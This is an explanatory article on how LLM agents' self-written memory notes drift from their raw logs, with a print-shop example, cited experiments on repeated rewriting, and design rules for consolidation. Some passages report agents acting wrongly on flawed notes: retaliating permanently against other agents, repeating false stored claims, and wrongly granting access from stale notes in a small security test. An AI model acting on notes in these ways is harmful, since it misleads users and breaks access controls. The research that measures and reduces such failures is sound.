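# Keeping an AI agent's summaries consistent with its raw records

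## Two records of the same events

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps. It reads messages, calls tools such as a search engine or an ordering system, reads the results and chooses its next action. Agents that run for weeks or months usually keep two records. One is a word-for-word log of what happened. The other is a set of notes the model writes about those events, which include summaries, lessons, opinions of the people and companies it deals with, and descriptions of itself. The notes are much shorter than the log, so later decisions mostly rest on them. But a note can misstate what is in the log, and an agent that reads only the note will act on the mistake.

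### Why an agent writes notes

A language model retains nothing between one call and the next. It works from its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and everything else has to come from storage outside the model. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the resulting cycle as two equations. Slightly simplified, they are:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

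$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as an email. A retrieval procedure $R$ selects whatever seems relevant to the email from the memory $M_t$, and the model $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ based on the email, the retrieved text and its current goals $g_t$. An update procedure $U$ then writes the action and its outcome $o_t$ into memory. The next step starts from the changed memory $M_{t+1}$, so the agent's actions and its memory affect each other. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

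The simplest approach is to store everything. The *raw log* is the word-for-word, time-stamped record of messages, actions and results, which the agent adds to but never rewrites. It soon outgrows the context window, and it is hard to read because raw histories are full of errors and failed attempts, as Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Storage to Experience*. The agent therefore keeps a second record, made up of notes. A *note* is any text or score that a language model derives from the raw log and stores for later use. A *party note* is about another person or agent, and the agent's notes about its own habits, abilities, history and commitments make up its *self-model*. The agent also writes notes to save space. In *compaction*, a summary replaces a long working context so that the agent can continue within its length limit. In *consolidation*, the model merges many log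 entries or older notes into fewer, more general ones.

A stored note is a separate entry from the history it summarizes. Luo and colleagues count this as an advantage because the note keeps the lesson without the noise. But it also means that nothing connects the note to the log unless the writer attached a *source link*, a stored pointer to the log entries the note is based on.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an agent both records as plain files, an append-only one for past events and another for knowledge, beliefs and techniques. They put 13 copies of the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours each, and reset the context every hour but kept the files. Some of the agents' skill depended on these files. One agent had written down that throwing a rock hard enough produces new building blocks. When the researchers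 erased every mention of the technique, that agent built two towers on average instead of six.

### The print shop

Suppose a purchasing agent orders leaflets and posters for a company from a local print shop. After eight orders, the raw log contains the following:

| Order | Entries in the raw log |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Each arrived on time |
| 5 | The shop emailed before the deadline to warn of a delay; the order arrived two days late |
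| 6 | Arrived on time |
| 7 | The agent cancelled the order because the company no longer needed it |
| 8 | Arrived on time |

Some time after order 8, the model writes a party note that says "unreliable, often misses deadlines" and gives a trust score of −3 on a scale from −5 to +5. The log shows one late delivery in seven, or 14%, excluding order 7, which the shop never had the chance to deliver. The model supplied the word "unreliable" and the number −3 itself, since neither appears in any log entry.

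### How a note can fail

The note's most obvious fault is *omission*. It leaves out six on-time deliveries and the shop's warning. Even a true note, such as "order 5 arrived two days late", would mislead a reader who had no other information. Every note shorter than the log omits something, so an omission is a fault only if the missing entries would have changed the decision.

"Often" is a different fault, *a stronger claim than the log makes*. One late delivery has turned into a habit. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, illustrate how this can happen by degrees: a user's liking for mildly spicy food becomes, over several rewritings, a love of very spicy food, and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. *Drift* is this growing disagreement between a note and the log as the model rewrites the note or as the log grows. (Researchers have measured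 how fast rewriting does the damage, which bears on how often to allow it.)

Suppose the model had written "cancelled an order after the shop ran late". The shop did run late and the agent did cancel an order, but the two events were unrelated. This is *a wrong combination of true facts*, and it is hard to catch because a checker that looks up each event separately will find both in the log.

The statement "the shop cancelled an order" describes a real event but names the wrong actor. This kind of *wrong attribution* may well explain the −3. Counting order 7 against the shop gives two failures in eight orders, or 25%, while the log supports 14%.

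A *stale note* had support when the model wrote it, but later events have made it false or doubtful. For example, "always delivers on time" accurately described the log after order 4, but order 5 made it false. Lam and colleagues rightly distinguish stale notes from invention, since better writing would not have prevented a note from going stale. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for undue deference to memory, an outdated memory can still affect an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one, so storing the newer fact may not be enough.

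*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026), which describes a memory system, gives a similar list from an engineer's perspective and adds faults that lie outside the note. Retrieval may miss the right note, or the model may receive the right evidence and still answer badly. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a wrong note until someone traces the error to its source.

### Contradiction and interpretation

"The shop cancelled order 7" contradicts the log, but "unreliable" does not contradict it in the same way, because no entry directly conflicts with it. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) grades the accuracy of a memory entry as corroborated, uncontradicted or contradicted, and "uncontradicted" is useful for judgements like this one. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) applies the stricter test of whether the earlier history supports the full meaning of the note. An *unsupported note* is one that fails this test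 against the log available when the model wrote it. A note can be sound even if its source links are incomplete. For example, "One late delivery in seven" is correct even if the writer linked only to order 5.

"Often misses deadlines" is harder to judge. It is wrong about the past on any ordinary reading of "often", but as a forecast it is only weak, because seven deliveries are a small sample. If every rate of lateness seemed equally likely beforehand, one late delivery in seven gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 53%. The log therefore doesn't rule out a shop that is late half the time, though it gives no good reason to expect one. A note that kept the count ("one late in seven, with warning") would let a later reader see how little evidence there is.

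Banning interpretation would avoid the problem, but agents do badly without it. The log covers the past, and the agent has to decide about order 9. Whether a two-day delay with warning makes a supplier unreliable depends on what the leaflets are for. The delay hardly matters if they are restocking a cupboard, but it makes them useless for a trade fair on Saturday. The log won't contain that judgement, so somebody has to make it. Du cites an experiment with simulated townspeople, each run by a language model, who periodically drew general conclusions from their observations. Without that step, their behaviour declined from coherent plans over several days to repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours.

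Agreement with the log also has a limit, because, as Joshi points out, a source can support a claim that is false. If the print shop's email wrongly blamed a courier, the log preserves that false excuse, and a note that repeats it as fact will pass any comparison with the log.

### Why the note does not reveal its own error

An agent that retrieves only the party note receives four words and a number. It would receive the same text if the shop had missed five deadlines out of seven. Rereading it cannot help, because the note omits the information that distinguishes the two cases. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Belief Memory*. Before the model writes a note, the evidence supports several hypotheses to different degrees (a bad shop, one bad week, a late courier). The model records only the most likely one and drops the others along with their probabilities, and no later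 operation on the notes alone can recover them.

The raw log lets an agent check its notes, which is the reason for keeping the log. In a *write-time check*, the agent compares a proposed note with the log before storing it. In *escalation*, the agent goes from a stored note back to the log before answering or acting.

A model that can read only stored notes tends to repeat a false claim when nothing in the notes contradicts it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents write claims to a common store, then asked a separate model questions that it had to answer from the store alone. When the store was empty, the model declined to answer in all 1,551 cases, so it was not making things up. When the store held one false claim and no true one, the model asserted the false claim in 97 to 99% of 553 questions,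 with little difference between three small open models and Claude Opus 5. When the store held a true claim as well as the false one, the model gave only the false value in 15% of 160 questions and both values in another 29%. The model had no other source to check, so the high figures reflect its reliance on the notes and do not measure carelessness.

Having the log in view helps, but some models still follow the note. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) provides the nearest measured parallel to the print shop. Each test offered two tools for a recurring task, with a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. The better tool then failed by chance in a scripted run, and a model wrote a lesson from that single failure. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the last result and the lesson, and had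 to name the tool it would call next. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

The log already contained every observation in the lesson. But models varied widely around the average. Six showed the effect clearly, while for the other five, all Claude or GPT models, Nakayashiki could show that it was below ten percentage points. Some of the choices were also defensible, because when the log did not state that failures were independent, a recent failure might really be evidence of a current fault. The effect was about 4 points where the log stated independence and 18 where it did not.

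Rewriting a note with new evidence at hand doesn't guarantee that errors are corrected either. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) traced an agent that rewrote its summary at every step and found that incorrect claims persisted despite observations that should have corrected them. They examined only one run, which shows that this happens but not how often.

### The self-confirming loop

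With −3 on file, the purchasing agent sends order 9 to another printer, so the log gains no new deliveries from the shop that could contradict the note. Du and Liao and colleagues both describe this danger using the example of an agent that stops calling a software service after a few errors and so never learns that it works. Seven more punctual deliveries from the print shop would lower the top of the 95% interval from 53% to about 32%, but an agent that has stopped ordering will not see them. Models seem inclined this way even without notes. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that small accidental preferences became stable when models chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs.

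The agent's distrust can also lead the other party to behave in ways that confirm it. Suppose the agent keeps ordering but acts on its distrust by setting tighter deadlines and sending only the rush jobs that other printers have refused. The shop now misses some of the deadlines. These late deliveries are real, so comparing the note with the log will show that they agree. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports an extreme form of this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Agents often answered a single defection with permanent retaliation, and cooperation collapsed on both sides.

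A low score changes how an agent reads new evidence, too. In the negotiations that *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studied, agents discounted the reasons that a low-trust party gave for its proposals, and hard bargainers turned down offers worth more to them than no deal. The print shop's next courteous warning would probably count as one more excuse. (Who should set such scores, and from what, is a question of its own.)

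An agent's errors can also reinforce themselves through its notes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule shapes the agent's later runs, from which the model then derives the same rule again. After half a year the store might hold four notes calling the shop unreliable, all based on order 5, and together they would be no stronger evidence than one note. For this reason *Memory Is a Derivation* does not count earlier notes as independent evidence for claims drawn from the same history. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), the store reached 99% false records without any attacker. After the initial step, the agent itself wrote every false record, in good faith, from what it had read. The researchers designed the setup to feed the agent's records back to it, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary agents.

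False notes vary in how much harm they do in practice. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old logs of GPT-3.5 agents that wrote a reflection after each failed attempt at a simulated household chore. One agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator displayed the correct task at the start of every attempt. The researchers then wiped the notes in 16 cases where the reflections were repetitive. In two of these, the agent succeeded on its first attempt, after previously needing seven and eight. In the other 14, it still failed within ten attempts, which suggests that it lacked the ability to do the task. The later GPT-4o-mini no longer mistook the task.

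The island agents of Cloos and colleagues were far more capable but could still be trapped by false beliefs. One recorded that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that throwing worked better. This was false. The agent was among the weakest tower builders, and erasing the belief raised its score for the tallest tower. Another agent had recorded as a fact that a certain rock could not be placed. It later corrected this by trying again at a greater height, and it used the rock to climb to the highest point on the island. A log contains the results of what the agent did but nothing about what it avoided. Agreement with the log is therefore weaker evidence for a note that has guided the agent's choices for months than for one the model wrote yesterday.

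## Keeping the raw log and limiting how often notes are rewritten

An agent can check a note only against what its log contains. If the entry for the print shop's seventh order were only "order 7 cancelled", nobody could tell later that the agent had cancelled it and that the shop was not to blame.

### What a usable log holds

Besides the time and the exact words, action or result, each log entry needs the name of whoever spoke or acted, and an identifier that never changes, so that a source link keeps pointing to the same place. A few entries from the purchasing agent's log might look like this:

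| ID | Time | Who | Action | Exact words or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 3 March, 09:14 | Print shop | Sent an email about order 5 | "Our cutter has broken. Your leaflets will arrive on Friday, not Wednesday." |
| 413 | 3 March, 09:15 | Agent | Replied | "Friday is fine." |
| 431 | 6 March, 11:02 | Print shop | Delivered order 5 | 5,000 leaflets, signed for at reception |
| 502 | 2 April, 16:40 | Agent | Cancelled order 7 | Ordering system: "Cancelled at customer's request" |

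The log should keep the exact words because a paraphrase, like a note, can leave out details. "Delay reported", for example, would omit the new date and the agent's consent to it. An action and its result are best logged as separate entries if they happen at different times. If the program crashes just after placing an order, the log will contain an order with no confirmation, and the agent can ask the shop before ordering again.

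Recording which notes the agent had in view when it acted is also useful. Someone who later counts the print shop's late deliveries can then check whether the score of −3 helped cause any of them.

Because the log is append-only, a mistaken entry stays where it is, and a later entry corrects it and cites its identifier. This keeps every source link valid, and it lets someone test a note from April against the log as it stood in April. It also stops the model from adjusting the evidence to suit the note. In the design that *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes, consolidation changes what the agent has written about its surroundings and plans but leaves the recorded history alone, so the agent can reconsider its old conclusions. An instruction in the prompt is weak protection for the log. The storage software should refuse any change. (A legal request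 to delete someone's data is the main exception, and it affects the notes built on that data too.)

### Storage costs little and reading costs a lot

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) uses an estimate that an American reads or hears about 100,000 words a day, or about 130,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). An agent that handles ten times as much would add 6 megabytes of text to its log each day, at six bytes a word, or 2.2 gigabytes a year. Names, times, identifiers and a search index might double that to 4.4 gigabytes.

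A worked example on the pricing page for *Amazon S3*, AWS's online storage service, uses a rate of $0.0265 per gigabyte per month. At that rate, storing the year's log costs 12 cents a month, or $1.40 a year. Screenshots and recordings would take far more space.

Reading the log costs far more than storing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million input tokens. The year's log contains about 475 million tokens, so reading it all once would cost about $3,800, some 2,700 times as much as a year's storage. Even at the discounted rate of $0.20 per million for text already in the service's cache, it would cost $95. For comparison, Anthropic puts the average cost of its coding agent at around $13 per developer per active day. In *EMBER*, Li, Banerjee and Che (2026) similarly note that an agent can store the bytes but uses up its context when it reads them.

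There is therefore no good financial reason to delete the log once a note exists. Reading a small part of the log is also cheap. If the print shop's eight orders take up 8,000 tokens, reading all of them costs about six cents, so the model can write a new party note from the original entries each time instead of revising the old one.

### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its notes

Many memory systems update their notes after every task, on the assumption that updates do no harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* and found that notes often helped at first and then got worse. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell through the hundredth, sometimes below the score without notes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success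 rate was 0.64 with notes from 8 examples and 0.20 with notes from 128, the same as with no notes.

The update schedule affected performance even when the evidence stayed the same. In ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, Zhang and colleagues compared notes that a model wrote in one pass over all the episodes with notes that it updated in small batches as the episodes arrived. The second method, called streaming, scored 17 to 38 points lower. Mixing different kinds of chores in one batch made the notes worse still. In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote a good set of notes and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then kept updating them. Performance fell, though the weaker writer may explain part of the drop.

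The cleanest test is ARC-AGI Stream, a sequence of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows several pairs of grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Zhang and colleagues generated the puzzles from six rules for selecting shapes (such as the largest, or those inside a frame) and seven ways of changing them (such as recolouring or shifting). Because they knew the rule behind every puzzle, they could see when a note confused two rules. They also supplied correct solutions, so bad evidence could not explain a bad note.

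In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote notes from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without notes. It then solved 18 of them using notes from a single pass, but 10 after ten rounds of streamed updates to the notes.

Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, and a set chosen because a model solved each puzzle once will include some it can't solve reliably. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times, the gap shrank. GPT-5.4 averaged 70% with one-pass notes and 56% with streamed ones. They also tested the model on the 33 puzzles it had solved in at least half of ten runs without notes. On these it averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of streamed updates and 38.5% after ten. The 58.5% is slightly inflated because they used the same runs to choose the puzzles, but that can't explain the 17-point fall between the first round and the tenth. After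 the first round, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since even a puzzle it could solve only 30% of the time would have a 3% chance of ten failures in a row.

The paper's own abstract contradicts its body by reporting a success rate as a failure rate. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles it had previously solved. In the body, its accuracy falls *to* 54%, so it fails on about 46%. (Ten out of 19 is 53%, which would make the failure rate 47%.) Zhang's web page about the paper, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, repeats the mistake but also gives the correct fall from 100% to 54%. A checker that searched the body for "54%" would find the number and pass the abstract's sentence, even though the sentence mislabels it.

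Zhang and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the decline, the length of the text and a poor prompt. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the models' scores by only 2 to 4 points. An automatic prompt optimizer raised accuracy with the damaged notes from 48% to 66%, but its prompt included an instruction to distrust them: "Treat any provided strategy only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule."

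Stronger models also had this problem. Zhang and colleagues ran four of them in OpenCode, a coding agent, with the largest reasoning budget each model allowed, and let them inspect, revise and delete their own notes freely. The scores below are percentages of 50 puzzles.

| Model | Without notes | Best score | Updates at best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
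| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

The caption to these results also mistakenly describes every model as falling to or below its score without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above that score. The caption then singles out GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but omits GPT-5.5, which ended 10 points below its score without notes.

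All four models finished below their best score, but that alone is weak evidence, because a final score can never be higher than the peak and the best of many scores is partly luck. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by only five or six puzzles. The other two models lost 11 puzzles each, which is harder to attribute to chance. The same caution applies to a comparison of seven published memory systems, all of which fell from their peak in at least one setting.

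### Which part of an update does the damage

An update can go wrong in three ways. The model may leave something out when it first turns an episode into a note. If it can see the existing notes, they may influence what it writes next. And it may spoil a good note by editing it. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues fed GPT-5.4 the same solved puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and changed only what the model could see or do at each update. They tested how well the model used the resulting notes to solve 50 new puzzles of the same types. Without notes, it solved 38.6%.

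| What the model could do at each update | Puzzles solved after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes in place | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with existing ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, with existing ones in view | 64.0% |
| Add notes, with existing ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no notes (the solver reads the raw solutions) | 76.6% |

The first row shows the ordinary procedure. Forbidding edits, so that the model could only add notes, raised the score by 6.8 points. This gain may be noise, because the ordinary procedure's score had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over ten runs. Letting the model delete whole notes too, but still not edit them, raised the score by another 14 points.

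The 70.0% result comes from changing the add-only version so that the model could not see its earlier notes while writing new ones. This one change raised the result by 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging step, but in their results the influence of earlier notes did more harm. This would also explain why streaming does worse than a single pass, since an early mistake can affect every later note. Hiding the old notes is not a practical fix. With eight puzzles per update, hiding them worked no better than showing them at either of the two points where both versions had scores. The version with hidden notes also could not detect duplicates, so its notes took up nearly four times as much text and eventually overran the context window.

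The solver scored 70.0% with the hidden-notes version, practically the same as the 70.4% it scored when it read the solutions in ordinary language. A note that the model writes once, directly from the evidence, may therefore lose very little. The solver scored 76.6% when the solutions were in program code, so the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, may come mostly from the format rather than from what the model loses when it first writes a note.

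Fewer, larger updates also helped. With 32 puzzles per update, the model went through the same 400 puzzles in about 13 updates and scored 59.0%, compared with 43.2% with one puzzle per update.

### How good evidence becomes a bad note

Zhang and colleagues describe three mechanisms, and Zhang's web page has real notes that illustrate them.

The first is *wrong grouping*. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a note about puzzles with shapes inside a frame. The note included a step for matching shapes, from a second type of puzzle, and a step for marking them with a colour, from a third. No puzzle in the set required all of this. The model could tell the types apart. When it could choose which examples to keep, it eventually collected examples of all six types, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. When it had to write a note after every eight puzzles, it had to generalize before it had seen enough. A purchasing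 agent would make the same mistake if it pooled the print shop's late leaflets with a courier's lost parcels and concluded that suppliers miss deadlines.

Notes can also *lose the conditions* under which they apply. A note from ScienceWorld recommended a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance, which is good advice for melting but not for freezing. Over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that consolidated all its past tasks together ended 203 points behind one that wrote notes on the current task alone. A judge model classed the consolidating agent's notes as too general about five times as often. Another note began with instructions to find the shape of maximum size. Fifty rounds later it referred only to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying which attribute. *Memory Is a Derivation* similarly reports that with each round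 of rewriting, more notes changed when an event took place or described a plan as something that had already happened.

The third mechanism is *overfitting*, or learning the examples too closely to handle new ones. When Zhang and colleagues kept giving the agent puzzles of a single type, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, a note based on eight orders of leaflets and posters might state that the print shop delivers within five days, though those orders don't show how long it takes to bind a book.

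Zhang offers a single explanation for much of this. The model writes each update as new text, based partly on text it generated earlier. Specific details are the hardest to predict, so they tend to drop out, and the note drifts towards the text the model would most likely generate for a good lesson. This explanation is consistent with the note losing the word "size", although the experiments did not measure how predictable the lost details were.

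### The case for consolidation

Zhang and colleagues concede that an agent with an ever-growing log will still need notes, and in their tests agents did better with some notes than with the past episodes they were based on. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with notes from one consolidation method, at most 70% with past episodes, and 68% with neither.

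In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 91% of tasks when it could see all the past episodes, 57 to 75% with notes from three consolidation methods, and 52% without any memory. The episodes were summaries rather than word-for-word logs. A model had summarized each one separately, and the summaries were not revised afterward. The result therefore supports summarizing each episode once and leaving the summary alone more strongly than it supports avoiding summaries.

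Zhang and colleagues also let the model decide at each step whether to keep a puzzle with its solution, delete it or consolidate it. It kept mostly raw examples. The solver did no better with only the consolidated notes than with no memory, while the raw examples alone gave nearly all the benefit. Using both added a few points.

The strongest result in favour of rewriting comes from Zou, who had Claude Opus 5.5 revise its notes after each of ten simulated days of conversation. By the end, the notes could hold 117,000 tokens, about 9% of everything the agent had read. With these notes, the agent correctly answered 76% of questions about those days. Another version, which filled the same space with the most recent conversation verbatim, answered 14%. On questions that needed facts from several conversations, the first version scored 71% and the second scored zero. The second version was at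 a disadvantage because it couldn't search the older log. Ten rewrites are also far fewer than 400, and Zou tested one model on three histories. Still, the experiment shows that a strong model can revise its notes several times and keep most of what matters.

In another condition, Zou changed details in 40% of the messages to plausible wrong ones before each rewrite of the notes. The model stored many of these errors as fact, and its score fell to 60%. Even when the right answer survived in another message, the agent got only 40% of those questions right, compared with 75% when the text was clean. This is another reason to protect the log from changes.

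Later evidence can also improve an old interpretation. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato in a simulated house. After it had found such objects in later episodes, its consolidated notes attributed the early failures to the number of moves that searching takes, an explanation that a summary of the first episodes alone could not have included.

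### Keeping sources beside the notes

Two recent designs try to make the record compact without losing the original words. EMBER, built by Li and colleagues, uses a trained model to pick excerpts to keep as a conversation comes in and to attach search keys to them, such as names and likely topics. The model has to choose before it sees any question, can keep only 8,192 tokens, and can't go back to the log. Li and colleagues score the answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

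| What the system could use to answer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.116 |
| Best rival with the same token limit | 0.177 |
| EMBER | 0.302 |
| Full log (two systems) | 0.365 and 0.454 |

Exact wording does not help if the agent keeps the wrong passages. A system that kept the latest ones scored 0.083, worse than the summaries. The agent also has to be able to find the passages again. Without search keys, EMBER retained nearly as much of the relevant evidence, but its score fell to 0.209. Part of its lead comes from training on the quality of the final answers, since it scored 0.224 without that training. Even the full system kept only 32% of the evidence the questions required. Excerpts like these are a good working record but a poor replacement for the raw log, which costs $1.40 a year to store.

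Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, describe SOMEM, a system that stores every original message as a record that nobody can change. The agent also maintains topic documents, which it can reorganize freely. Every statement in a topic document includes the date of the event and links to the source records. When the agent proposes an edit, ordinary program code checks that the records are intact and that each link leads to a real entry. If a check fails, the system keeps the old version. After a successful edit, the code rebuilds a timeline and an index of links from the new text, so the model doesn't have to keep several versions of the same facts consistent.

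On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations, SOMEM answered 89.0% correctly. The same model answered 84.2% correctly when it read the whole conversation, and 80.3% with Mem0, a system that stores short extracted facts. Fu and colleagues then blocked access to parts of SOMEM's memory. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points without the source records, to about the same level as Mem0, and by 2.9 points without the topic documents. The notes were useful, but the sources contributed more. The notes also increased the amount the model read in this test. Its final request for each question averaged about 18,600 tokens with the topic documents and 4,700 without them.

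SOMEM is also expensive. The whole test cost $230, compared with $7 for Mem0, although discounts for cached text would reduce that to $96. The code can confirm only that a source link works, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell whether the source supports the statement. For example, it would accept "The shop cancelled order 7" with a link to entry 502.

### When to consolidate

The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that newer systems treat when to consolidate as a separate decision, while older ones consolidated as a background routine. The experiments support a few rules for that decision.

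1. Log every event at once, but wait with the note until several related entries have accumulated. The agent must be able to read the waiting entries in the meantime. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) tested a system that held new material in a larger buffer before writing it to memory, and the share of answers containing the expected wording fell from 22.4% to 19.5%.

2. Sort the entries by party, task and circumstances before merging any of them, and leave doubtful cases separate. In the same comparison, a stricter threshold for merging did slightly better than the default (22.8%), while forcing each stretch of conversation into a single topic made another system worse.

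3. Write the new note from the log and not from the old note. The model can look at the old note afterwards to find duplicates and disagreements. Zhang and colleagues did not test this order, but it should limit the influence of earlier mistakes without letting duplicates pile up.

4. Replace a note as a whole, and never edit it in place. If each version has a date, the agent can go back to an earlier one.

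5. Test the notes regularly on a fixed set of past decisions, and compare the results with what the agent achieves from the log entries alone. No number of updates is safe in general, since the four models that managed their own notes peaked anywhere between 32 and 128.

6. Don't consolidate at all if the entries are few and cheap to read.

The print shop's eight orders take up only 8,000 tokens, so the agent hardly needs a note on the shop yet. If it writes one now and another after order 16, it should write the second from the log entries for all sixteen orders. Reading them would cost about 13 cents, and the phrase "often misses deadlines" would not carry over from the first note to the second.

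## Writing a note that claims no more than the log

Suppose the purchasing agent's log also contains entry 640, a message of 12 May in which a colleague in marketing writes, "I heard the print shop is losing its driver, so deliveries will probably be slow this month." The model could record this in a note as "The print shop lost its driver and delivers slowly." An agent that reads the note in September will believe two things the colleague never claimed.

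### What the wording has to carry

| | Message in the log | Bad note | Better note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who said it | A colleague, who had heard it from someone else | Missing | "A colleague in marketing had heard..." |
| How sure they were | "probably" | No doubt at all | "probably" |
| When it held | "this month" | No limit | "in May" |
| Planned, reported or observed | A report of a coming event, and a forecast | Two accomplished facts | "was losing its driver", "would be slow" |

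The better note reads in full: "On 12 May a colleague in marketing had heard that the print shop was losing its driver, and thought deliveries would probably be slow in May." It is about three times as long as the bad one.

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) lists the first three rows as things a rewrite can lose while keeping the claim itself. The fourth row matters because the agent's signature for a delivery is better evidence than the shop's report of one, and a delivery the shop only plans may never happen. Notes about people need one more category. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates what a system has seen about a person from what it has concluded about them, and "unreliable" is a conclusion.

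Models tend to make a claim sound more certain when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a judge model compared how certain each version sounded. Depending on the model and the task, certainty changed in 12.5 to 75% of the rewrites, and most models raised it at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. In one rewrite, a model presented a lung disease as the explanation when the radiologist had offered it as one possible explanation. Adding instructions to the prompt, including one to preserve certainty, removed the upward bias for the scientific sentences, but certainty still rose or fell in about 40% of the rewrites. Human annotators agreed only weakly about which of two texts sounded more certain, so people might dispute some of these changes.

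A note can lose a fact's time limit by changing a single verb. "I am working at Corvida" suggests the job may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" sounds settled. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues had three models write notes on 381 such pairs (*Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, 2026). In 210 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left "works" alone, and no pair showed the reverse. The memory systems Mem0, Graphiti and Letta also made the same change.

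Some models that later read the notes acted differently depending on the verb form. With notes eight months old, GLM-5.2 acted without first asking the user in 64% of cases when the note contained "works" and in 40% when it contained "is working". Kimi K2.6 did so more often with "is working", and the verb form made no difference for several other models. Telling the models that wrote the notes to preserve the tense stopped two of them from changing it but made two others change it more often. Storing the user's own words in the note was more reliable and restored the difference in GLM-5.2's behaviour.

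How often notes lose such details depends on what is in the log. Kwon classified bad notes from two collections. In the first, based on conversations full of rumours, 11 of 20 notes had dropped a hedge, a source or a similar qualification. In the second, based on business email, only two of 29 had, and the other 27 contained a wrong, invented or inferred claim. For example, one email asked two people whether the logistics department could build a report, and the model wrote that they worked together in logistics. The proportions are rough, because one person labelled the email notes and repeated only 70% of the labels on a second pass. Still, a purchasing agent's log is mostly business correspondence, so invented claims are probably the bigger problem in its notes, and preserving hedges won't prevent them.

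### What agents do with a flat note

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how agents act on notes that have lost these qualifications. The agent controls access to a company's resources, and a fictional employee called Alice asks to use them. Her access level can be viewer, editor, administrator or owner. The agent can grant a request, deny it, or pass it on undecided if it can't establish Alice's level. In most of the tests Alice is really a viewer, so the agent should grant her very little.

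The five main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, all well behind the best current models. The scenarios were small and artificial, so the percentages are not estimates of how often agents go wrong in practice.

In the most important test, which involves no attacker, someone mentions early in a conversation that Alice has become an administrator, and she later loses the role. Kwon gave four such conversations to each of two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide 16 requests using each product's notes. When the conversation also mentioned that Alice had lost the role, both products recorded it and the agent granted no requests wrongly. When the store never received the correction, the agent wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests (69%) with Mem0's notes and 12 (75%) with LangMem's.

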